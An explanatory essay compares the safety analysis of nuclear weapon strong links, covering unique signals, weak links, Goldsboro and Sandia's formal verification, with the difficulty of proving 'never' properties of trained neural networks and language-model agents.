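# Analyzability of nuclear strong links and of neural networks

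## The nuclear safety switch, the learned policy and the argument that contrasts them

A strong link is a small electromechanical switch inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks firing energy from the weapon's critical parts until it receives one specific signal, so that a crash, a fire or a lightning strike does not set the weapon off. A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The two have almost nothing in common as machines, but people want to make the same kind of claim about both. Weapon designers claim that a strong link will practically never let energy through by accident, and they argue for this from its design and known physics. Developers of AI systems would like to claim that a network will never do certain things, but nobody can yet argue for that in the same way.

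One can argue from this contrast that AI systems cannot have the assurance that nuclear weapons have. Judging this argument requires a little knowledge of nuclear weapons and of how AI systems are trained.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem. The two requirements conflict because any part added to prevent an accident can itself fail during authorized use, as Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that develops the weapons' arming, firing and safety systems. When Sandia's engineers wanted extra sensing switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army resisted because the switches might fail during authorized use.

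The earliest weapons met the "never" half because crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the high explosive until shortly before use, so there was no complete bomb to go off. A surprise attack would not leave time for assembly, so in the late 1950s designers switched to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already in place.

Safety now depended on switches in the firing lines. A small motor turned many of the "ready/safe" switches using 28 volts from the aircraft, and a loose wire in a wreck can supply the same voltage. Other switches closed when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through nearly the same conditions. Donnell (2011), in the slides for *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counted 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently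 between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error.

### Goldsboro and the burned boards

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed in flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. Neither exploded. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes Sandia's report on what happened inside each bomb. The breakup started the fuzing sequence in both weapons, partly by pulling out pins meant to prevent it. The first bomb came down under its parachute, nearly intact, and its arming switch, which was on "safe", prevented it from detonating. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The crash turned the indicator drum of its switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch contacts, which the bomb needed to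 fire.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports his finding that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms was not effective in the air and that the breakup had disabled two more. That left one low-voltage switch, which "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Jones also noted, as Weaver reports, that crews had flown other weapons with this switch already enabled because of shorted wires or human error, which was his answer to the possible argument that the switch had done its job.

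The Goldsboro accident frightened people, but later tests did more to change the engineering. Before those tests, analysts had calculated the odds of an accidental detonation from assumptions about how broken hardware behaves. They assumed that a soldered joint would melt in a fire and open the circuit, and that a short to ground would turn the bomb into a dud. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, describes the large probability tables, fault trees and computer models based on these assumptions, some of which had no technical basis. A short to ground, for instance, might only spread the damage.

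A new safety group at Sandia began experimenting in the late 1960s. It found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, that circuit boards could melt and short in new places, and that an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The engineers put the remains in what they called the "burned board room" and showed it to managers and visiting officials. In the paper accompanying the slides, Donnell concludes that hardware may fail to protect anyone in an accident unless it was designed specifically for accidents.

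Accidents also combine hazards. In December 1964 a B-58 carrying five nuclear bombs slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) notes that the original designers had not anticipated this combination. Designers can add the missing case to their list afterwards, but the next accident will involve another case that is not on it. In the mid-1970s a formal review of the US stockpile could not show by analysis how unsafe a given weapon was.

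### The parts of the solution

Sandia's engineers stopped trying to predict how the weapon's wiring would behave. Instead, they made a few parts predictable and designed the weapon so that its safety depended only on those parts.

The *exclusion region* is the volume that holds the parts the weapon needs to detonate. A barrier around it keeps out any energy that could set them off. But a perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, so the barrier needs a gate, called the *strong link*. Kenderdine's *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks* describes it as an energy switch with a built-in combination lock. A weapon normally has two strong links of different designs, so that an unforeseen weakness in one does not make both fail. Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers have kept strong links mechanical because mechanisms are predictable and deterministic.

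A strong link is unlocked by the *unique signal*, a sequence of usually 24 events of two kinds, engineered so that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce it. The weapon holds no copy of the signal until a crew deliberately arms the weapon, and most strong links jam in the locked position if they receive a wrong sequence.

Any strong link will fail in a severe enough fire, so the weapon also has a *weak link*, a part that it needs in order to detonate and that fails permanently before the strong link does. The weak link is usually a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point. Donnell's slides give an example in which the capacitor fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream, which the weapon needs in order to work, is gone by the time the lock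 softens.

### How low "never" has to be

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the US military to the Atomic Energy Commission, put numbers on the "never". They are still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved this August, sets these limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation, before the weapon has received its enabling signals:

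- in normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and operations that everyone expects, at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per weapon lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, meaning conditions such as fire, crash or lightning in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe, at most one in a million (10⁻⁶) per accident or exposure.

The second limit is conditional on a crash or fire having occurred, so designers cannot use the rarity of such accidents to meet it. Before 1968, some agencies factored in that rarity and others did not, and nobody could tell which weapons met which standard.

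So "never" does not mean zero, and the order acknowledges that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. Designers reach the limits by multiplying failure probabilities rather than by observing failure rates. Wolfgang estimates that confirming a one-in-a-million device by test would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the production line would ever make for the weapons. If two safety subsystems each fail at most once in a thousand accidents, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. With three such subsystems, it is at most 10⁻⁹. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

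### The learned policy

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, which may represent the brightness of pixels or fragments of words. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own multipliers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Units in the next layer do the same with the outputs. The multipliers are the network's *weights*, and a large language model has billions or more.

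Training sets the weights. Developers start from random values, run an example through the network and compute a *loss* L, a number that measures how far the output was from the one they wanted. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program takes a small step that way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word fragment that came next. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts answers or whole tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

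The result is a *policy*, the learned rule by which the network turns what it observes into an action or output. Nobody wrote this rule down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes an older kind of AI, expert systems, which run on handcrafted if-then rules and have been used for decades in automated systems, including in nuclear operations. An engineer can read such a rule and object to it. A network's weights can also be read, since they are all stored in a file, but a single weight does not correspond to any rule that a person could check. According to a report for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the nature of machine-learning algorithms often makes it impossible to walk through how a system reached its decision.

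A computer can run through all 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences of 24 events of two kinds, but it cannot run through every possible input to a language model. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long, a number with about 4,700 digits. Engineers can prove that an adding circuit is correct for more inputs than anyone could list, because its regular structure lets one short proof cover them all. But nobody has found a structure in a large trained network that supports such a proof about the things people most care about.

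A *language-model agent* is a language model inside an ordinary program that treats some of the model's output as commands. The model produces a line of code to run, a page to open or a message to send. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is over. A bad output can therefore do much more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, because the program may have deleted files before the user sees the mistake.

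### The argument

No published work seems to argue from strong links to neural networks, so what follows is a reconstruction.

1. A strong link's safety rests on analysis that covers every relevant input and condition.
2. No analysis of like coverage exists for a large learned policy.
3. A claim that something will "never" happen, at very low probability, needs such analysis, because testing cannot supply it.
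4. No analyzable component (roughly, one whose design lets an engineer establish a stated property for every relevant input and condition) can confine such a policy.

Conclusion: assurance of the nuclear kind does not carry over to AI systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises. By premise 3, a "never" claim needs analysis with full coverage, either of the policy or of something that confines it. Premise 2 rules out the first option and premise 4 the second. Premise 1 instead shows that at least one real device has the assurance in question. If premise 1 were false, the conclusion might still hold, but there would be no contrast with the bombs, because they would lack the assurance too.

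*AI and World Models* (2026) is the closest published work to premises 2 and 3. It argues that engineers usually have a theory that predicts what their device will do, but that no such theory exists for neural networks, so good test results cannot be confidently extended to live use. For all a user can tell, an unsafe case may lie arbitrarily close to a tested one. The paper also claims that future engineers, or even a superintelligent AI, could not remedy this. Premise 2 does not need this much stronger claim, because the premise concerns only the analysis that exists. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, approach the subject from the classical assurance of risky computer systems and also hold that testing alone is insufficient.

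Other writers have applied nuclear safety practices to AI. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends robust design and a nuclear-style safety culture, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned audits and redundant defenses among the tools worth borrowing. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) is more cautious, noting that AI systems fail in many ways while reactors fail in a limited number of typical ones, and that the failure probability of an AI safety mechanism is harder to assess. These recommendations do not change the conclusion, because a developer can follow all of them and still have no grounds for claiming a one-in-a-million failure probability.

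Premise 4 is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because the nuclear case seems to count against it. After the burned boards, Sandia's engineers put the warhead's wiring on the far side of a barrier and analyzed the gate, rather than learning to predict what the wiring does in a fire. Anyone who takes the strong link as a model should at least try the same approach with a neural network, and there is little published support for the claim that it must fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique guarantees sufficiently high safety, since every technique depends on fallible people and equipment, and recommends several layers. Weapon designers fit two strong links for the same reason. The better reason to take premise 4 seriously is that a strong link only has to keep energy out of a closed volume, while an agent that sends messages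 and runs code can do harm through the same channels that make it useful.

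## What it means for a device to be analyzable

The argument's first premise is that a strong link's safety rests on analysis. Weapon designers use the word themselves. Donnell calls a response predictable if it is certain to happen, judging by knowledge of "identifiable, analyzable, testable, controllable, and verifiable attributes". He does not define "analyzable" any further, so the argument needs its own definition. A device is *analyzable* for a property if its design lets someone establish that the property holds for every relevant input and condition. For a device D, a property P, a set of inputs I and a set of conditions C, that means establishing

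P(D, i, c) for every i in I and every c in C.

For a strong link, the set I contains every sequence of events that might reach the switch. C contains fires, crashes, lightning strikes and ordinary handling, and P is the property that no firing energy gets through without the unique signal. A test checks one pair of i and c, while an analysis has to cover every pair.

### Why nobody can test safety in

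Donnell argues that engineers cannot "test in" the safety of a strong link. Showing that a part survives an accident often destroys it, so the part that passed cannot be the one in the weapon. Destructive tests in the specified environments are also prohibitively expensive, and Sandia lacks the facilities for them. Even with unlimited money and facilities, he argues, no number of tests would be enough, because nobody knows which accident will happen. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can occur together or one after another, and designers have to assume the worst order. Five hazards can occur one after another in 120 different orders, and each can also vary in severity, such as the heat of a fire or the force of an impact.

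Sandia's engineers take samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life and test some of them to destruction. Donnell describes this testing as confirmation that the components perform as expected. The safety claim is based on the design, and the tests show that the hardware still matches it.

This is why his list puts "testable" next to "analyzable". A melting point is both, because a chemist can measure it on a scrap of material without burning a bomb, and an engineer can then use the measurement to reason about fires that nobody has staged. To make sure that every part really is made of that material, designers keep the number of safety-critical features small, mark each one with a special symbol, restrict changes to them, and check the materials and manufacturing steps. Donnell admits that reviewers always find aspects of a design that fall short of the perfection implied by "assured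 safety".

### Exhausting the logic and bounding the physics

The inputs and conditions in the definition require different kinds of reasoning. A strong link's lock moves in steps, so it has a finite number of positions and can receive a finite number of 24-event sequences. A person can check all of these by hand or with a computer.

Heat, force and voltage vary continuously, and nobody can list every possible fire, so the engineer needs a bound. Donnell's designers get it from what he calls first principles, meaning built-in characteristics of a material such as its melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength. Suppose again that the capacitor serving as the weak link fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. However the fire flares up or dies down, the temperature has to pass 300°F before it reaches 1,100°F, so the capacitor fails first. This holds for every fire,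 as long as the two parts heat up together. A jet of flame could reach the strong link while the capacitor stays cool, so the designers have to rule that out separately.

Donnell requires a weapon to stay safe in any accident, including those its designers did not foresee. Only a bound can meet this requirement, because a list of accidents covers only the ones they foresaw.

### Analyzable for what?

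It is easy to confuse being analyzable with being simple, deterministic, visible or explainable. Some awkward cases separate them.

A cryptographic hash function is a short public program that scrambles any message into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. It is simple and deterministic, and anyone can follow each step. Some of its properties are easy to establish, such as that the output always has 256 bits and that the computation always ends. But nobody knows how to determine whether any 100-bit message produces a string that begins with 100 zeros except, in effect, by trying the roughly 10³⁰ possible messages one at a time.

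A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys a few equations. But if someone swings it hard, nobody can predict its position minutes later, because any tiny error in measuring its starting position keeps growing. Its tip will still never be farther from the pivot than the combined length of the two arms. If the pendulum starts from rest with too little energy to lift either arm upright, neither arm will ever go over the top. As with the capacitor and the fire, these limits hold for every possible motion, and we can know them without predicting which motion will occur.

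A device can be analyzed without being understood. Suppose somebody rolled dice to fill in a lookup table with a trillion rows, each giving the output for one input. The table would be far from simple, and nobody could explain its entries, but a computer could scan all of it in hours to check that no row contains the command FIRE. This method does not work for a language model, because a table of all its possible inputs would not fit in the universe.

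The last case is a large neural network whose developer has published all the weights. Anyone can download it and inspect every multiplication, and some properties are easy to establish. At each step, a language model gives one probability for each fragment in its vocabulary, the probabilities add up to 1, and the amount of arithmetic has a known limit. But nobody can establish that the model will never give a user dangerous medical advice, because there is no method for proving this and no exact specification of "dangerous medical advice".

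Analyzability is therefore relative to a property, so premise 2 has to be stated for specific properties. It would be false if it covered everything one might want to know about a network, but it is much more plausible for the properties that would make a model safe to use. Likewise, the strong link's designers claim only that it keeps energy out until the right signal arrives, which is about as narrow as a useful safety property can be.

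Explaining a device's answers is also different from analyzing the device. Even a good explanation of why a network gave a particular answer covers only one input. The scan of the lookup table is an analysis because it covers every input, though it doesn't explain any of the answers.

### Opacity is relative to a person

Philosophers of science have a related concept, *epistemic opacity*. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything in the process that matters for judging its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of this. He is writing about computer simulations, most of which are too fast and complex for any group of humans to follow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*,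 notes that accounts in this tradition typically attribute opacity to the person's limits, such as a lack of technical skill.

Being able to follow every step of a computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for analyzability. A program that checks a billion cases is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because no human could follow all its steps, but it can still establish a property. A patient person could work through every step of a run of the hash function with pencil and paper and be no closer to answering the question about the 100 zeros.

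Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the public's technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Publishing a network's weights addresses the first and a good course addresses the second, but neither does much about the third. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: what the algorithm is, how code realizes it, and how that code runs on particular hardware and data. Engineers can have a published network's code and a record of any run, but they don't know the algorithm that training has put into the weights. In a weapon, the hardware deserves more suspicion because a fire can change it while the program is running.

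### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

There is a mathematical limit on the analysis of computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a decider, H, existed, one could write a program K that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", K runs forever; if H outputs "runs forever", K stops. When K is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about K and cannot exist.

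In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never sending the command FIRE. For any program p and input x, one can write a program q that runs p on x with all output muted and then sends FIRE. Program q sends FIRE exactly when p stops on x. A checker that could determine whether any given program ever sends FIRE could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Mayo (2017), in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, summarizes the two results as showing that no algorithm can predict the behavior of a generic information-processing system.

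These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about a particular program and methods that work for every program of a restricted kind. For example, a program that can only send the commands OPEN and CLOSE will never send FIRE, and we can show this without a universal checker.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A device with N bits of memory has at most 2^N states, so in principle one could check them all. Mayo nonetheless calls such a device "effectively undecidable" unless its structure makes the check easier, because the number of states grows exponentially with N. A device with 300 two-valued variables has more possible states than there are protons in the universe.

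Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015) say in *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints* that designers get around the halting problem by describing the system in a language constrained enough to analyze. The paper ranks three kinds of machine from least to most analyzable: Turing machines, which can run any program; pushdown automata, which can store things only in a stack, where the last item in is the first out; and finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory.

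Proving properties of a neural network is hard because the network is large and lacks a structure that a proof could use, though researchers do prove some properties of small networks. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because one pass through a network is a finite calculation that always stops. The theorem is more relevant to a language-model agent that writes programs, runs them and stores the results, since apart from its finite memory such an agent can compute whatever a general program can. Even then, a designer could restrict what the agent's commands can do.

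### The middle case: digital controllers in weapons

Strong links are still mechanical, but many other weapon components are not. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, report that weapons are getting more digital components because they must adapt to changing threats. Digital logic has no physical property like a melting point that limits its behavior, and one wrong bit can change everything that follows. The Sandia team concludes that testing cannot guarantee that such components meet their always/never requirements, and that engineers have to reason about them mathematically.

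In *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017) describe the controllers as mostly simple but subject to many complicated safety, security and reliability requirements. They consider this combination ideal for *formal verification*, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets an exact specification for all inputs in a stated range.

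Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Q*, explain Sandia's method using a coffee machine. The engineers start from requirements in plain English and draw a *state machine*, a diagram of the situations a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The coffee machine starts in Ready. A coin moves it to Confirm, and the confirm button moves it to Brewing and sets a counter to 0. The counter goes up by one with each tick of the clock. When it reaches 2, the machine dispenses the coffee, resets the counter and returns to Ready. If the customer cancels during brewing, the machine goes back to Confirm, but only while the counter is below 2.

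Next, an analyst writes each requirement in a logical notation. The machine must never go back to Confirm when the coffee is done, which becomes

AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2).

A means "on all paths", G means "in every state along the path", and the exclamation mark means "not". A *model checker* is a program that explores every state the machine can reach from its starting point. Three situations and three counter values make nine combinations, few enough to check by hand. The cancel button works only when the counter is below 2, and the only other way out of Brewing resets the counter, so the machine never reaches Confirm with the counter at 2. If the machine could reach that state, the checker would print a *counterexample*, the sequence of events leading there. The engineers could use it to repair the design.

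The proof so far is about a diagram, but the device will run C code. The analysts therefore prove *refinement*, meaning that the code does only what the diagram allows, so the diagram's safety properties also hold for the code. A compiler called CompCert, which has its own proof of correctness, then translates the C into machine instructions, so a proof connects each layer to the one above it.

*Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* (Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) compares model checking with random testing on toy circuits modelled on a strong link's job, which is to accept one sequence and reject all others. A program generated more than 7,000 circuits, some of them faulty, for sequences of up to 64 bits. The model checker judged every circuit correctly and produced a wrongly accepted sequence for each faulty one. The team also ran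 1,000 random tests on each faulty 32-bit circuit and found none of the faults. This comparison understates what testing can do, however, because a computer could have tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit sequences.

Their second experiment is more convincing. Two alarm sensors share one counter. When a sensor detects an intruder, it reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If the other sensor updates the counter between the read and the write, that update is lost. After ten intrusions at each sensor the counter should stand at 20, but it can end at 2. The first sensor reads 0 and pauses while the second records nine intrusions. The first then writes 1, which wipes out all nine. The second reads this 1, pauses while the first records its remaining nine, and writes 2. A model checker found this worst case within minutes on a desktop computer. Ten million random simulations,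 which took about an hour, never produced a count below 9. The example is simplified, but the team based it on a flaw in a real Sandia design.

### What such a proof leaves out

A model checker proves only the properties it is given. Mayo and colleagues point out that developers have to describe the undesired behavior in advance. At Sandia, an analyst translates Word documents into state machines and logical formulas by hand, so a requirement that nobody wrote down, or that the analyst misread, is not proved.

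Even small controllers can have too many states to analyze easily. To analyze several state machines that run side by side, Sandia's software merges them into one large machine with a state for each combination. Pollard and colleagues find that merging more than two or three machines is often difficult in practice, and the resulting file can run to many gigabytes.

A proof also covers only the model. Pollard and colleagues treat the behavior of the hardware interfaces as an axiom, which they admit could introduce mistakes. Morris Wright and colleagues note that CompCert's proof does not extend to the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, or to the standard C library. The problem is worse in abnormal environments, because the signals in a burning circuit may no longer be clear zeros and ones. Proving that a circuit's logic is correct does not show how well it tolerates errors in its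 gates. Sandia National Laboratories' *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011) compares two circuits that both correctly add any pair of one-bit numbers. When each gate had a 1% chance of error at every step, one circuit got an average of 0.10 output bits wrong and the other 0.73.

Designers can include faults in the model, for instance by letting a damaged gate output anything at all and checking whether the safety property still holds. In Mayo's talk, a model checker examined two adding circuits for every possible single-bit error over a 20-step run. In one circuit, only an error in the last five steps could corrupt the result, while in the other an error at any step could. This does analyze an abnormal condition, but it depends on the modeled faults being at least as bad as the damage a fire does, which can only be determined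 through physics.

The same 2011 Sandia presentation warns that verifying a system's components does not generally verify the system. Each alarm sensor counts perfectly when it runs alone, so an engineer could prove both correct and still ship a system that counts 20 intrusions as 2. The flaw exists only in the timing between the sensors. To combine proofs safely, engineers have to state what each part assumes about the others and prove that the others satisfy those assumptions. Ruthruff and colleagues listed this as an open research problem in 2012, and Sandia's more recent work still leaves much of it for future work.

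Because of these limits, Sandia's teams have come to think that systems should be designed for verification. Morris Wright and colleagues write that applying an arbitrary verification technique to an arbitrary design is "doomed to failure". In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues prefer not to wait for a finished design to check. They would start from the simplest abstract model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the safety properties still hold. Mayo and colleagues suspect that this also makes a system more robust in ways that nobody has proved. Random testing found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers but none in the core of CompCert, which was developed together with its proof. LLVM, a compiler project that received some formal analysis only afterwards, did no better than the others. A few compilers are weak evidence,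 and CompCert's developers were presumably careful in other ways too. Ordinary neural network training is very far from this practice, because the loss does not measure how easy the resulting network will be to analyze.

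## How a strong link is analyzed

Sandia's engineers designed strong links for analysis from the start. The part that recognizes the unique signal, the *discriminator*, has so little logic that a person can check all of it by hand. In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Spray and Cooper (1992) compare the discriminator to a maze where every step offers two paths, one of them a dead end, and there is no turning back. The two paths correspond to the signal's two kinds of event, which the engineers label A and B, such as a long and a short voltage pulse. Steel teeth inside the switch represent the correct order of A and B events.

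The discriminator takes one event at a time. The right event for the current position moves it one step forward. A wrong event locks it, and in modern strong links no electrical signal can free it. Input that registers as neither A nor B has no effect. With 24 positions and two kinds of event, there are 48 cases to check, and 24 of them advance the switch while the other 24 lock it. So exactly one of the 2²⁴ possible sequences opens the switch, regardless of what produced the sequence.

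Designers accept that an accident may produce A's and B's, because stray voltage on a damaged wire can easily produce either. They therefore work out how likely an accident is to produce the right 24 events in the right order. The pattern usually isn't secret, since it protects against accidents rather than people.

### Accidents are not coin tosses

If each event were as random as a fair coin toss, the probability of the correct sequence would be (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million, for any pattern. But Spray and Cooper warn that "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random". The layout of cables, the choice of materials and the software all bias what a damaged weapon system does. Nobody knows these biases, and finding them would require analyzing the whole system in every kind of accident, which the designers want to avoid.

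Their first example is a pattern of 23 A's followed by one B. With a fair coin it has the usual probability of 6 in 100 million. Suppose instead that some fault produces an A 23 times out of 24. The probability is then

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64. The switch is the same and its logic is still perfect, but the pattern resembles something that a fault might well do.

The designers choose a pattern with 12 A's and 12 B's so that a bias toward either event makes an accident less likely to open the switch. Let x be the probability of an A, and suppose for now that the events are independent. A pattern with a A's and b B's then has probability xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ, which is highest when x = a/(a + b), the share of A's in the pattern. With 12 of each, the worst case is x = 1/2, so the designers don't have to assume that A's and B's are equally likely in an accident.

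### Accidents with a memory

Having equal numbers of A's and B's is not enough to make a pattern unlikely to occur by accident, because events in an accident may depend on each other. For example, a live wire swinging between two others could touch one to make an A and the other to make a B, producing ABABAB and so on. An alternating pattern also has 12 A's and 12 B's, but once the wire has made the right first contact, it will produce the rest of that pattern with probability 1.

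To deal with this, the analysis lets the probability of each event depend on the event before it. Mathematicians call these first-order conditional probabilities. A pattern of 24 events contains 23 overlapping pairs, and the analyst counts how many are AA, AB, BA and BB. After an A, the accident produces another A with some unknown probability p and a B with probability 1 − p, so the pairs that start with A contribute p^AA × (1 − p)^AB. As before, the worst p is the one that matches the pattern's own proportions, AA/(AA + AB). The same reasoning applies to the pairs that start with B. Multiplying the two parts gives Spray and Cooper's formula for the worst case:

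P_max = [AA/(AA+AB)]^AA × [AB/(AA+AB)]^AB × [BA/(BA+BB)]^BA × [BB/(BA+BB)]^BB

The formula leaves out the probability of the first event, which makes the result slightly pessimistic.

Two short invented patterns illustrate the method. In ABABA, B always follows A and A always follows B, so an accident in which each event depends only on the one before it could, in the worst case, produce the pattern with probability 1. AABBA contains one each of the pairs AA, AB, BB and BA, so each of the four factors is 1/2 and the worst-case probability is 1/16, the same as if a coin flip decided each event after the first.

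For 24 events the pairs cannot be perfectly equal, because 23 is not divisible by four. The best available counts are AA = 6, AB = 6, BA = 5 and BB = 6, or the same numbers in another arrangement. The worst case is then

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1.2 in 10 million. This bound covers every accident in which an event depends on nothing earlier than the previous event, however strong the bias. Nobody has to know which accident will happen.

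### Where the mathematics stops

In an accident, each event may depend on more than the one before it. Spray and Cooper give the example of ABBA repeated six times. This sequence has 12 A's and 12 B's, and its pair counts are as even as they can be, so the formula again gives 1.2 in 10 million. But if each event depends on the previous two, four rules are enough to produce the sequence: after AB comes B, after BB comes A, after BA comes A, and after AA comes B. A process that follows these rules and starts with AB produces the whole sequence with certainty.

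One could also balance groups of three, four or more events. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, explains why Sandia stops at pairs. Dependence on more of the preceding events is only one of many kinds of dependence, and patterns that are too evenly balanced are easier to produce by simple computation. He gives an example that has equal numbers of A's and B's, balanced pairs and about the right number of unbroken runs, so it passes the usual statistical tests. Yet it differs in only one event from the output of a tiny circuit with five storage cells, of a kind engineers commonly use to generate random-looking bits. A damaged system could conceivably contain such a circuit.

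The designers add rules based on experience of how things go wrong. Processes tend to continue once begun, so a pattern may not have more than four events of the same kind in a row. Natural processes also tend to be regular, so single A's, double A's and so on must occur in different numbers from the corresponding groups of B's. A pattern also may not contain long repeated stretches, including ones that repeat backwards or with A and B swapped. A computer checks all of the roughly 17 million sequences. Hundreds meet the numerical rules, and only tens also meet the rest. Experienced staff then review these, and Cooper reports that they can reject a pattern "on the basis of discomfort alone".

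People admire the analysis of strong links for its rigor, but Cooper defends some discomfort with it. The statistical tests find only the regularities that somebody thought to test for. Cooper cites a colleague's remark that someone who kills three cockroaches on the kitchen floor should not conclude that none are left in the house. No pattern is safe from every conceivable process, and Cooper shows that three overlapping oscillations, sampled 24 times, can reproduce a pattern in actual use. An accident would have to produce the right frequencies and timings, which seems very unlikely, but no theorem establishes how unlikely.

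The same concern about dependence explains why there are only two kinds of event. Four kinds would allow a shorter signal, since four events of four kinds have 256 possible sequences, as many as eight events of two kinds. But in an accident where A always leads to B, B to C and C to D, only the first event of the pattern ABCD is left to chance, so the probability of producing the pattern is 1/4. For an eight-event pattern of A's and B's with well-balanced pairs, Cooper calculates a worst case of 1/216. With more kinds of event, a pattern has fewer places where the same kind is followed by different kinds, so each dependence can raise the probability more.

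### Why 24 events

The goal for each safety subsystem, which includes a strong link and its signal, is a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in an accident. A subsystem can fail because the accident produces the signal, because electricity bypasses the switch, or because the switch fails mechanically. When these three probabilities are small, the total is approximately their sum. If an accident generated events like flips of a fair coin, a signal of 10 to 14 events would be long enough to meet the goal. But the designers wanted the signal to contribute an insignificant part of the total, leaving nearly all of the allowed failure probability to the hardware, because a signal is easy to lengthen and there are practical limits to how tough a switch can be.

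The pattern is also meant to leave room for mistakes. Spray and Cooper say it can tolerate a 100- to 1,000-fold loss of safety from unrecognized weaknesses. They acknowledge that the number 24 comes partly from engineering judgment as well as probability calculations. Cooper's later range for a modern signal runs from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the result of the formula, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, after a rough allowance for further kinds of dependence. The upper figure is 40 times below 1 in 1,000 but only four times below 1 in 10,000, so the margin is smaller than 17 million sequences would suggest.

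The signal's length also depends on whether the switch locks after a wrong event. An early strong link could be reset and tried again, because the delivery system needed that option, and its signal had 47 events. The designers assumed that an electrical fault might keep making attempts for 30 days. If each attempt took 30 seconds, an illustrative figure, the fault would make 86,400 attempts. With a 24-event signal and a worst-case probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per attempt, the fault would have about a 1% chance of opening the switch.

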